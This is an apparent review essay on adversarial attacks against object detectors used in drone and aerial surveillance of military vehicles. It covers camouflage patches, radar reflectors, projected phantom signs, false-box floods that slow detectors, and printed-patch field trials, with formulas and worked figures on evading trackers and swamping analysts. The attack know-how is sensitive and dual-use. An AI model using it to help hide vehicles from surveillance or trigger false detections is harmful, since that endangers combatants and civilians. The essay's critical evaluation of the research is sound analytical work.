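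Wise and Plested measured the trade-off more directly. They alternated between making a patch more effective and bringing its colours closer to those of the aircraft underneath. As they gave more weight to colour, the colour difference fell from 2,635 to 1,809 and then 854 on their scale. Mean average precision rose from 11% to 36% and then 68%, about the same as for a plain white patch. The final patch, which they call imperceptible, still had a difference of 2,855. They calculated this difference with a formula for colour perception and report no test with human observers.

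In *Camouflaged Adversarial Patch Attack on Object Detector*, Kim, Yang and Oh (2023) of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development attacked YOLOv5 using pictures of tanks. They computed their patches using measures that armies use to assess camouflage, and report that the patches looked more natural and performed competitively. Schwegmann (2022), in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, explains that a design doesn't automatically deceive both people and networks, because the features that catch a person's eye aren't the ones a network has learned to use. *VFACamou* (2026) seeks a compromise between the two aims for soldiers' clothing seen from drones.

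Fang and colleagues asked participants which of three methods best matched a vehicle to its reference area. Participants preferred the new method in 53.1% of cases for immediate surroundings and 85.3% for typical features of the scene. This shows that the repainting looked more fitting than the alternatives, but the comparison didn't measure how often a person searching the picture would overlook the vehicle.

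How much a patch's visibility matters depends on who sees the image. Adhikari and colleagues assume that software screens drone footage and passes only its detections to an operator. A patch that suppresses the detection can then be bright, because nobody looks at that frame. Visibility would matter if people spot-checked the footage or if a patch detector like Van Etten's were used.

### Reflectors in radar images

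Zhang and colleagues tested in simulation whether metal corner reflectors could disrupt the detection of vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. Radar-absorbing paint might also hide a vehicle, but they judged it very costly and unlikely to be used on objects on the ground. They used a version of MSTAR, a public US Air Force collection of radar images of military vehicles, that sets cropped vehicles into larger radar scenes. They trained a detector to find the vehicles and tell ten types apart, and it reached a mean average precision of 57%. When they added the calculated echo of a reflector about 30 cm wide to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32%.

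Reflectors at random places in the scene left the score unchanged at 57%. For a few pictures, the researchers tried every possible position for three reflectors and found that they harmed detection most when placed close together near one vehicle. The researchers then retrained the detector on vehicles with a reflector at the centre. It scored 56% on such vehicles, almost as high as on vehicles without reflectors.

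Zhang and colleagues concluded that the tactic is poor, partly because bright spots attract attention and may lead to inspection by a camera or a human analyst. Their retraining result is strong evidence against this tactic, but it covers only one size of reflector in one position. They expected large enough reflectors to hide a vehicle completely but did not test this. Retraining could not recover a vehicle hidden that way, because its echo would no longer be in the data.

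### Taken for something else

If the software misses a tank, it gives no alert, so nobody checks. If it labels the tank a lorry, the operator still knows something is there and can zoom in, but may give it a low priority or send the wrong weapon. A military vehicle may escape attack if it is labelled as civilian, and labelling a civilian lorry as a tank may get it attacked. Few testers count these errors separately, although they should because the consequences are so different.

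Van Etten designed most of his patches to prevent detection, but two only to make the detector mistake one class of vehicle for another, such as a car for a truck. The stronger of these two cut the F1 score to 0.29, about as much as his best patches for preventing detection. The score counts a car labelled "truck" as an error, so it doesn't distinguish missed vehicles from mislabelled ones.

Confidence scores are even harder to interpret, because a classifier whose confidence in "tank" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 may still label the image a tank. Farlow, Garratt and colleagues (2023), in *The race to robustness*, placed up to four small altered discs in photographs of cars, tanks, ships and animals. The confidence of three image classifiers fell by 40.4% on average, and by 21.1% when the discs held only random noise. The results were also erratic. With discs 10 pixels wide, one disc cut a classifier's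 confidence to 0.02, but three left it at 0.46.

Making a model give an answer the attacker has chosen is harder, but researchers have done it. Adhikari and colleagues cite work by Aurdal and others, whose patches made an image classifier label a naval vessel as civilian. *GeoThreat* (2026) extends such attacks to vision-language models that interpret overhead images. It computes the image changes on several substitute models at once to steer the answer towards the attacker's chosen content.

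The best recent evidence on armour comes from a test of camouflage rather than a computed attack. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on seven types, including Leopard 2 and T-90 tanks and self-propelled howitzers. Mean average precision was 86.6% for uncovered vehicles and 56.8% for camouflaged ones. It was 54.1% with branches and other foliage, 60.4% with nets, and 75.4% with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves the outline visible.

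The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles stayed clearly visible, so Stein and colleagues attribute the loss to confusion between similar types rather than to missed vehicles. This is plausible because six of the seven types have much the same barrel, turret, hull and tracks, but the researchers don't report the two errors separately. Training on pictures with synthetic camouflage raised the score to 69.9%. Drawing black bars across the training pictures instead raised it to 62.6%, so a good part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

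Branches and nets lowered the score by about 30 percentage points, and using them required no knowledge of the model. Studies of computed patterns usually compare them with random noise or with each other. A comparison with a well-placed net on the same vehicle, photographed from the height of a drone, would be more useful to a crew choosing how to cover a tank.

### What stored images leave out

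Pasting a patch into a stored image gives the attacker advantages that a physical patch would not. The position of every vehicle is already recorded, so software can centre the patch and scale it exactly. The patch never creases, gathers mud or reflects the sun, and nothing on the vehicle blocks it. It also avoids the blur and compression that a real camera adds before the picture reaches the detector. Some researchers imitate a few of these effects with random noise, rotation and contrast changes, but they choose the range of each themselves.

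The splinter patterns were particularly sensitive to colour. Recolouring the same shapes removed most of the effect, and when only one colour was changed, the patterns still worked only if the change was small. Fading, dust and evening light all change colours, so they could weaken the patterns outdoors. The researchers did no physical tests and left colour calibration for later work.

A pattern can fail entirely at a distance, as it did in the Jeep trial. Experiments on stored images also seldom test how a pattern performs as a drone circles the vehicle, which may be detected if the pattern fails from one side for a few seconds.

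Nearly all the detectors in these experiments are public models trained on public pictures, and the researchers attacking them often had full access to them. An army's own detector may be better or worse trained, and its output may be combined with data from a thermal camera or radar, or with a person's judgment. The researchers also tested most attacks against an opponent who does not respond. When Zhang and colleagues let the radar operator retrain the model, almost all of the effect disappeared.

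## Experiments that make detectors report objects that are not there

An attacker can invent a truck by pushing one box above the detector's threshold, whereas hiding a real truck requires pushing every box that covers it below the threshold. But the invented box needs the class "truck" and a size and position that fit the scene, and its score has to change more. With a threshold of 0.5, an empty stretch of road that scores 0.01 has to gain almost 0.5, while a truck that scores 0.55 disappears if its score falls by a little over 0.05.

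### Raising a score and keeping it up

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, computed patterns of both kinds. For an invented object, the computer adjusts the pattern to make this total as small as possible:

L = (1 − C) + β Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

C is the detector's confidence that the box over the pattern contains an object. Each pⱼ is the probability it assigns to class j, and yⱼ is the attacker's target value, 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. The first term favors a confident box, the second favors the chosen class, and β sets the balance between them.

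Zhao and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, a detector that searches each frame at three scales and reports an object if it finds one at any scale. This makes it easier to create a false detection than to hide a real object, which requires fooling the detector at all three scales. Their attack targeted the scale for small objects, which relies on the fewest pixels.

Detectors also learn what usually surrounds an object. In outdoor tests, patches meant to hide a stop sign worked in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole and in 53% when it had one. By the same reasoning, it should be easier to make a detector report a nonexistent truck on a road than in a lake.

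The false object must then persist across frames, because software usually passes detections to a tracker. The tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame, matches new detections to those predictions, starts a track for each unmatched detection and drops tracks that go unmatched for too long. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites earlier work suggesting that an attack on a detector may have to succeed more than 98% of the time to change the tracker's output.

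The success rate an attacker needs depends on the tracker's settings and on whether the aim is to invent an object or hide one. Suppose a tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row and drops it after 30 frames without one, and an attack works in 63% of frames, independently of one another. An invented object gets a track after about 8 frames on average, or a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second, and will almost never lose it. A truck hidden in 63% of frames is still detected in the other 37% and gets a track after about 30 frames on average, or one second, so a success rate that is ample for inventing an object is far too low for hiding one. In practice, successes come in runs, so both times would vary widely.

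### A poster detected as a stop sign

Zhao and colleagues printed a pattern as a poster 60 cm square and filmed it with a phone from a moving car, starting each run 25 metres from the poster. YOLOv3 reported a stop sign in 63% of frames on a straight road at 6 km/h and in 76% at 30 km/h. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the figures were 81% and 78%.

In separate recordings on a cloudy day, the poster worked in more than 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, at angles of up to 60 degrees. On a sunny day, success fell quickly beyond 15 metres because of reflections. The hiding patches, by contrast, worked best from far away and from the side. This makes sense because distance blurs the details of false and real signs alike, and a detector that can't make out the details is likely to report nothing.

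A drone's camera is usually much more than 25 metres away. At 500 metres, with the same lens, the poster would have to be 12 metres across, longer than many trucks, to fill as much of the frame. A zoom lens would reduce the size needed, but the attacker doesn't choose the drone's lens.

The poster transferred unevenly to detectors that the researchers had not used to compute it. It worked in 48% of outdoor frames and 52% of indoor frames on Faster R-CNN, 47% and 20% on R-FCN, 56% and 2% on Mask R-CNN, and 8% and 0% on SSD. Patches meant to hide stop signs worked on Mask R-CNN in only 9% of outdoor frames. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this detector is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes them hard to hide and easy to fake. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch trucks half hidden by trees also makes trucks harder to hide and easier to fake.

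These detectors are all from 2018 or earlier. It is also easy to make a detector report a stop sign that is not there, because stop signs are flat and look much the same everywhere.

### Projected and briefly displayed images

An attacker may not need to compute a pattern to fool a detector. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed ordinary pictures of objects, which they call phantoms, to two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye unit issued false notifications about a projected road sign.

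In another test, described in *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into nine frames of a fast-food advertisement, for a total of 500 milliseconds. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television standing in a campus road, and the Tesla, driving on autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The project's website, also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, gives the duration as 125 milliseconds. A driver is much less likely to notice a sign that appears for 125 milliseconds than one that appears for 500.

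The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found no solid object where the camera found one, but the car acted on the camera's detection. Nassi and colleagues think the manufacturer preferred the car to brake to be safe. If so, the result depends as much on a rule for settling disagreements between sensors as on the vision model, and the designer of a reconnaissance drone could choose a different rule. The experiment is still unusually good evidence, because the researchers tested complete commercial products without access to the models inside.

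Other researchers have extended the method. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes how to hide phantom road signs in printed advertisements. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a test that projects false lane markings onto a track, and notes that such markings exploit the model's intended function rather than a flaw in it. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes using nineteenth-century stage illusions against face recognition, which requires neither a computed pattern nor access to the model. It warns that sharper sensors can be more vulnerable to good fakes if the system has no check for fakes.

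Projection works better on a dark road than on a battlefield. By day, the projected image has to be bright enough to show up in sunlight. At night, a drone is likely to use a thermal camera, which records heat and would barely register the image.

### Floods of false boxes

An attacker may also want the detector to report thousands of false objects to slow the software down. *Overload* (2023) describes this as a variant of inventing an object, but with a different purpose.

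Detectors commonly put several boxes on the same truck. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, discards every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If none of n boxes overlap, the software discards nothing and makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 40 million for 9,000.

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a single pattern that they could add to any frame of driving video to make the detector report many small, separate boxes. They also wanted the detector to keep finding the real objects, so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. They computed the pattern on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others, with full access to a small version of YOLOv5.

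| Input | Boxes entering suppression | Time for suppression | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Milder pattern | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Stronger pattern | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

Random noise of the same strength did not slow the detector. The milder pattern may have multiplied the number of comparisons by more than 10,000 but the time spent on them by only six, presumably because the processor makes many comparisons at once. Total processing time rose by 45%.

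On video, the stronger pattern cut the processing rate from about 40 frames a second to 16. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251% increase in processing time, but each frame took 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 150%. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would move 1.2 metres between processed frames instead of 0.5, a difference that hardly matters if the drone is looking for trucks. Missing four in five real objects would matter far more, so the stronger pattern is better understood as a way of hiding objects.

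Both patterns cover the whole frame, and the researchers added them digitally. Someone who can do that to a drone's video already controls the feed and has simpler options. The patterns also failed to transfer between models. YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 output ten boxes or fewer and ran no slower when given a pattern computed on YOLOv5, although a pattern computed on all three models together slowed each of them.

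Muller, Song and colleagues, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, call the earlier flooding attacks physically infeasible, because an attacker can't alter the sky and a large enough patch would block most of the camera's view. Their own attack projects patterns onto available surfaces such as roads and buildings. It increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and delayed results by up to 8.1 seconds. The attacker needs a second camera to follow the scene and a projector bright enough for the patterns to show up under other light, and the researchers mostly assumed that the attacker knows the victim's detector.

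### Attempts to reproduce the slowdowns

*Latency NMS Attacks*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, re-tested four of the digital floods, including *Overload* and *Phantom Sponges*. It could not reproduce the claimed slowdowns, found that the attacks did not transfer to other models, and reports that all three defences it tried worked. It concludes that the attacks, in their current form, are "just fantasy". The lead author, Monteuuis, also helped to develop the projector attack, which the paper did not re-test.

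The survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues reports that the re-test covered 15 YOLO models, and that the universal patterns failed even when the researchers moved from one set of driving pictures to another. But the conclusion about hardware rests on a calculation. The researchers timed suppression with artificial boxes on seven platforms and worked out how many boxes a harmful delay would require. With suppression on a graphics processor, no attack could reach that number. On an ordinary processor, an attack on YOLOv5 could still cause a two-second delay, which could matter for a cheap drone with no graphics processor.

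The best-performing defence limited the detector's output to ten objects per frame, which cut the detections under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. As the survey points out, this limit applies after suppression, so the result doesn't show that the detector ran any faster. The limit would also discard two trucks from a column of twelve.

Some newer detectors don't need non-maximum suppression. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *TrackFlood* that false boxes can overload the tracker instead, because it compares every detection with every existing track, and each false track lingers after its box has gone. They tested three such detectors on driving video, using a small computer of the kind found in vehicles. The attack didn't slow the detectors themselves. When the changes to the images were too small to notice, the whole process took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long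 with one common tracker, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as large, the worst combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. The tests assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and direct access to the pixels.

Slowing a detector from outside therefore looks possible but difficult, and the best-supported delays at realistic attack strengths are small. The false boxes may be a bigger problem than the delays if people have to look at them.

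### How much of this involved military imagery

None of these papers reports a test on military images or a military detector. Most of the experiments used street scenes filmed from the ground, with stop signs, pedestrians and cars as the objects.

Research on overhead images has concentrated on hiding objects from detectors. *ARMOR* (2026), which develops a defence for aerial car detection, assumes an attacker who puts a patch on the roof of their own car to avoid being detected. Woo and Lee describe overhead detectors in general as relatively underexplored targets. Armed forces may have run unpublished tests of attacks that make detectors report vehicles that are not there. The closest public evidence comes from accidental errors, such as the Jeep that detectors reported as two vehicles.

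It is hard to predict how well the street results would carry over to drones. Vehicles look small in a drone's images, and Zhao and colleagues found small objects easiest to fake. But a pattern on the ground would also fill few pixels, and software could use the drone's altitude to calculate how large a truck should appear and discard boxes of the wrong size, including most of the tiny ones in a flood of false detections.

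### When a computed pattern beats a decoy

Armies used decoys long before automated detectors existed. An inflatable truck has roughly the shape, size and shadow of a real one, so it may deceive the analyst as well as the detector. Its maker doesn't need access to a model. It should also work on many different detectors, because they are all trained to recognize trucks, and it may keep working after the opponent retrains. A detector trained to reject good decoys may also start to reject real trucks. With a heater or a metal reflector, a decoy can also affect thermal cameras and radar.

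A computed pattern has none of these advantages. The Tesla tests further weaken the case for using one, because plain pictures of the object were enough to cause a false detection. A truck painted on canvas might also fool a drone directly overhead, though it would look flat from the side.

The pattern's main advantage is that people don't recognise it. An attacker could use it to set off an automatic response without anyone nearby noticing a false weapon, or to make software report civilians around a target, which raises legal questions. Both uses work only if nobody checks the picture. A pattern might also score higher than a real truck, which would help if software shows analysts the highest scores first. A single sheet could produce many false detections, while a decoy usually produces one.

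### What false detections cost the analysts

Suppose a team of analysts can check 50 detections an hour, and the detector reports 20 real vehicles and 10 false ones an hour. The team can check all 30. If an attacker raises the number of false detections to 200 an hour, the team can check only 50 of the 220 detections. If it picks them at random, it will review on average 20 × 50/220, or about 4.5, of the real vehicles and leave about 15.5 unreviewed.

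More generally, with R real detections, F false ones and time to check C, the average number of real vehicles left unreviewed is

R × (1 − C/(R + F)), whenever R + F is greater than C.

| False detections per hour | Total to check | Real vehicles left unreviewed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 220 | 15.5 |

The first 20 extra false detections only use up the team's spare time, but after another 50 the team no longer has time to review half the real vehicles. With 200 false detections, the number of real vehicles reviewed would vary by chance, from one to eight in most hours. Checking every detection would take 4.4 hours, by which time many of the vehicles would have moved.

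Analysts can review detections in order of score instead of choosing at random. If the 20 real vehicles score highest, analysts will review all of them in the first 24 minutes. If at least 50 false detections score higher than every real vehicle, they will review none of the real ones. Raising the threshold shortens the list but removes the truck under the trees, which scored 0.42.

The time needed to dismiss false detections also depends on their source. An analyst can dismiss all 190 extra boxes at a glance if they lie on one printed sheet, but has to check each one separately if they come from 190 decoys spread over a district. A good decoy also takes longer to rule out than a strange pattern. The team can record each decoy's position and ignore it on later flights until someone moves it.

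## Field trials with printed patches and painted vehicles

Most of the patterns described so far were tested only on a computer. To test one outdoors, researchers have to print it, fix it to a vehicle and film it from above, and few have done this with full-size vehicles. The main trials used one to three ordinary cars and detectors that the researchers had trained or downloaded themselves. An American team concluded that printed patches hardly work when filmed from the air, but an Australian team found that they greatly lowered a detector's scores.

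### The Jeep trial

Zhang and colleagues hired a photographer to film a Jeep Wrangler from a drone as it drove around a desert property in California. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trial in more technical detail. The drone recorded 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and sometimes descended towards the car.

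The researchers trained one version of Faster R-CNN on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on drone images of a Humvee in the Californian desert. They computed patches with full knowledge of each version and first pasted them into stored images from the same three datasets. The table gives mean average precision for the larger of two patch sizes.

| Detector trained on | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
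|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Cars seen from aircraft | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| A Humvee seen from a drone | 71% | 71% | 2% |

The satellite version hardly worked even on clean pictures, so the drop in its score means little. The other two scores fell almost to zero, though the patch didn't always hide the vehicle. Average recall, which measures how many real objects get a box, even a low-scoring one, fell from 62% to 1% for the cars but only from 77% to 73% for the Humvee. The patch also produced many false boxes, which lower average precision if they score higher than the box around the real object.

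For the field trial, the researchers printed two patches on sheets of matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, and smaller ones on paper and fabric. They fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They also filmed the Jeep without patches as a control, but did not print a random pattern for comparison. From about 100 feet up, detectors that normally put one box around the Jeep put two on it when patches were in view, as if it were two objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared.

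Hartnett and colleagues are harsher, reporting that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible because the researchers designed the patches to attract false detections and suppress real ones nearby, not to split the detection of a Jeep in two. The trial also lacked a random printed sheet for comparison, so it is unclear whether the computed pattern caused the split or whether any large panel on the roof would have done the same.

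The patches still worked after printing. When the researchers photographed them close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects. Patches pasted digitally into the desert pictures also worked. But when the researchers photographed the whole Jeep with several patches on it, the detector no longer reported false objects.

The researchers suspected that size was the main problem. Each pixel in the satellite pictures covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across. The printed sheet was 40 times narrower and would fill only four pixels by four at that resolution. In one digital test, shrinking either the patch or the picture only slightly, to 89.5% of its size, removed the effect completely. The researchers also computed a patch meant to work at anything from half to double its size, but it did no better.

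Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker might need patches the size of football fields at the distances at which real surveillance aircraft operate. This is plausible for patches like theirs, since the larger one, at 320 pixels, would be 96 metres wide in a satellite picture. But a pattern computed to hide one car would not necessarily need to be that large.

### A detection every 3.3 seconds

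Zhang and colleagues calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that fails in 1% of frames allows an average of one detection every 3.3 seconds. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are uncorrelated, as a note to their report acknowledges.

That assumption is unrealistic. In a test for *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. The car moved only 6.5 cm between frames, so consecutive frames looked almost the same. The detector reliably found the person holding blank paper, but failed completely when the person wore a patch printed on an A4 sheet. The researchers compared patches by how long the person stayed undetected, which makes sense when failures come in long runs.

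Correlated errors lengthen the gaps between detections, but they also group the detections together, which helps a tracker that needs several in a row. In the table below, the success rate stays at 99% and the frame rate at 30 frames a second, and only the average length of a run of detected frames changes. A run has the same chance of ending at each frame.

| Average run of detected frames | Average time between runs | Average time between runs of three or more frames |
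|---|---|---|
| About 1 (uncorrelated errors) | 3.4 seconds | 9 hours |
| 2 | 6.7 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 10 | 33 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 30 | 100 seconds | 107 seconds |

If the detector's errors are uncorrelated between frames, a tracker that needs three detections in a row would confirm the vehicle about once in nine hours, even though the detector finds it every few seconds. If detections come in runs of ten frames, the vehicle goes undetected for about half a minute at a time, but the tracker then usually confirms it. Correlated errors therefore make the patch much less useful against this kind of tracker.

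A patch might, for example, fail only when seen from a single 3.6-degree range of directions. A drone that circles the vehicle once a minute would then get 18 detections in a row on every circuit.

Zhang and colleagues had in mind a more sophisticated tracker that can link single detections. Between detections 3.3 seconds apart, a truck moving at 15 metres a second covers 50 metres, and the software would have to recognise it as the same vehicle. That is easy on an empty road but harder in traffic, and if the gaps are long, even this tracker may lose the vehicle at a junction. The 99% figure was hypothetical and far above what their own patches achieved.

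### Three cars on a street and in a car park

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) report much better results for the attacker in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They had full knowledge of the model they attacked, a version of YOLOv3 trained on the same collection of aerial images that the Jeep researchers used for one of their detectors. They filmed from a building 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

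The researchers tested two printed patterns. One was a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres for a car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the car. The researchers computed each pattern using hundreds of pictures of the street or car park where they would use it, then filmed the cars with and without the patterns.

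The table shows the average object score with the pattern as a share of the score without it, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Pattern and conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street, parked in sun | 25% | 29% | – |
| Roof, street, parked in shade | 26% | 20% | – |
| Roof, street, moving | 34% | 29% | – |
| Around the car, street, parked in sun | 43% | 75% | – |
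| Roof, car park, parked in sun | 51% | 75% | – |
| Roof, car park, parked in shade | – | – | 21% |

If a car scores 0.9 without a pattern and the detection threshold is 0.5, a pattern that reduces the average score to 25% of its original value would bring it to 0.23, and the detector would miss the car in most frames. A reduction to 75% would bring it to 0.68, and the detector would usually still find the car. The patterns on the street therefore worked well, but the detector would probably still have found the white car in the car park.

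As in the Jeep trial, the researchers tested random patterns only in software. On the street, random roof patterns lowered scores by 29%, while the printed roof patterns lowered them by 66% to 80%. In the car park, random patterns lowered scores by 51%, and the printed patterns did no better on the grey car (49%) or the white car (25%). Only the blue car's result was clearly better, and its score had started lower than the others'.

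Woo and Lee repeated the digital experiments on the street pictures and added a third layout, with strips only on the left and right of the car. The strips on three sides lowered object scores most, by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof pattern and 67% for the two strips. But the roof pattern lowered average precision slightly more, to 6.0%, versus 7.5% for the three strips.

Their paper also presents field results, in which the roof pattern did better than the strips around the car. These results come from Du and colleagues, whom the table's caption cites, and the frame counts in the two papers are identical. The papers therefore provide evidence from only one field trial.

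The reversal is also less certain because only two cars allow a direct comparison, both parked in the sun and filmed from the building. For the grey car, the remaining score was 25% with the roof pattern and 43% with the strips. For the white car, it was 29% with the roof pattern and 75% with the strips. Nobody tested the strips from the drone, because the cars in the car park stood too close together. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground suffer more from small errors in placement and changes of viewpoint, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. This explanation is reasonable, but neither team tested it.

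Computing the patterns with simulated weather did not reliably make them more effective in any of the three layouts. As with the roof pattern, strips computed with weather lowered object scores less than strips computed without it, but lowered average precision more, even when the test pictures contained simulated weather. Du and colleagues printed only patterns computed without weather, so the field trial can't show which measure is more reliable.

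### A car wrapped in computed camouflage

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a whole Peugeot 307 in printed matte film. They had computed the pattern against YOLOv3 for a different car, so they stretched and trimmed it to fit. They took 394 pictures of the car before and after wrapping, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They then ran six public detectors that they had not used to compute the pattern.

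They also compared the results with earlier tests in simulation and on a small model car. The table gives the share of cars that three of the detectors missed, without and then with the camouflage.

| Detector | Simulation | Model car | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |

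The camouflage had some effect on the real car, but much less than in simulation. YOLO11, a newer detector, missed the car 7.4% of the time after wrapping, up from 4.4% before. Faster R-CNN and another detector, SSD, missed it less often after wrapping. About a week passed between the two sets of pictures, so differences in light and camera position may account for changes of a few percentage points in either direction.

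The camouflage raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 30 percentage points on the model car but by only 2.5 on the real one. Model cars were therefore a poor substitute for real ones, which weakens other evidence from scale models, such as the "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, which used printed patterns on 1:24 models of an Audi.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, also used die-cast model cars, and none of their printed patterns succeeded in 21 comparisons at a suitable range. They calculate that the true success rate is probably below 13.3%. Their simulations had predicted 12.1%, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the attack.

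Di and colleagues thought their camouflage was most effective from above, where the wheels and other unwrapped parts are hard to see. In 26 pictures from a drone, detectors labelled the car "snowboard", "cell phone" or "bottle". But Di and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or how the same detectors labelled the unwrapped car from above. The detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Hartnett and colleagues found that a detector trained only on COCO had a mean average precision of zero on clean overhead pictures of cars, so the detectors might have mislabelled the Peugeot even without the camouflage.

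None of these trials tested uncomputed stripes like those on Russian trucks.

### Why patterns weaken outdoors

Printing an adversarial patch and filming it can remove most of its effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that digitally added patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed patches lowered it only to 0.90.

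A shortage of pixels is the most serious problem for a pattern seen from a drone. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many cells of a pattern fall within one pixel of the picture:

ρ = Rg/s

Here R is the number of cells across the pattern, s is the pattern's width, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. With 256 cells across 2 metres and pixels of 5.6 cm, ρ is about 7, so the camera blends a block of roughly seven by seven cells into each pixel. The whole pattern is only 36 pixels wide. An attacker can allow for this by computing a coarser pattern, but that leaves fewer ways to change the score. Distance can matter even at close range. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests of 30 printed patches in which average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres.

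The viewing angle changes the pattern's shape in the image. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested printed patches indoors under controlled light. A patch still worked when rotated by up to 40 degrees about two of its axes, but not by more than 20 degrees about the third. A drone can approach from any side, so an attacker has to expect much larger rotations.

Colours also change when a patch is printed. The end-to-end tests found that 99.34% of pixels differed between digital and printed patches, although this figure doesn't measure how large the differences were. Shrestha and colleagues measured the colours that their printer could produce and computed patterns using only those. The attack became weaker on some models but stronger on others, so a limited set of inks doesn't necessarily weaken an attack designed for it. Outdoor light is harder to plan for. When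 Schack and colleagues lit a scene with a coloured lamp, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the patch in view. When they imitated the same light in software as closely as they could, it was 0.14, which made the attack look far stronger than it was.

The camera then changes the pattern further. Bright areas can exceed the sensor's range and turn plain white, which erases the pattern. Schack and colleagues found that their printed patch stopped working when this happened, while dimmer light made little difference. Overexposure may explain why the car-park patterns did worst on the two cars in the sun, though on the street the sun made little difference to the grey car. The wrapped Peugeot's pattern worked less well in the evening, when YOLOv5 missed the car in only 7.6% of pictures, compared with 17% by day, perhaps because the camera lost the finer detail. Cameras also sharpen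 and correct pictures differently, and Woo and Lee cite research showing that this can strongly affect an attack.

Motion blurs fine detail. A truck crossing the camera's view at 20 metres a second moves 4 cm during an exposure of 1/500 of a second, which is less than one pixel in the example above. At 1/60 of a second, it moves 33 cm, or about six pixels, and much of the pattern smears. Motion had a small effect on the side street, where the grey car's remaining score rose from about 25% when parked to 34% when moving, and the white car's score hardly changed. The researchers don't give the cars' speeds.

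### Why the Jeep and street trials disagree

The American and Australian trials differed in almost every choice that affects an attack.

| | Jeep trial | Street and car-park trial |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the computation | Raise the detector's overall error | Lower the highest object score |
| Pictures used to compute the pattern | Existing collections from other places | New pictures of the same place |
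| Pattern's size in those pictures | Fixed in pixels, and up to 40 times the printed width or more | Matched to its real size on the car |
| Changes allowed for | Size, for one patch only | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise |
| Camera height | Mostly 120 metres | 40 and 60 metres |
| Counted as success | The intended errors | Any fall in the average score |

Height can't be the whole explanation. Below 100 feet (30 metres), the Jeep was closer to the camera than the Australian cars were, and the patches still did little more than split its bounding box. How each team computed its patterns probably matters more. The Australian team prepared each pattern for one place, one camera position and the size at which it would appear, and designed it to directly lower the detector's score for the car underneath. The Jeep team computed patches to disturb whole images, then printed them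 at a very different size and used them in a landscape that two of its three image collections did not resemble.

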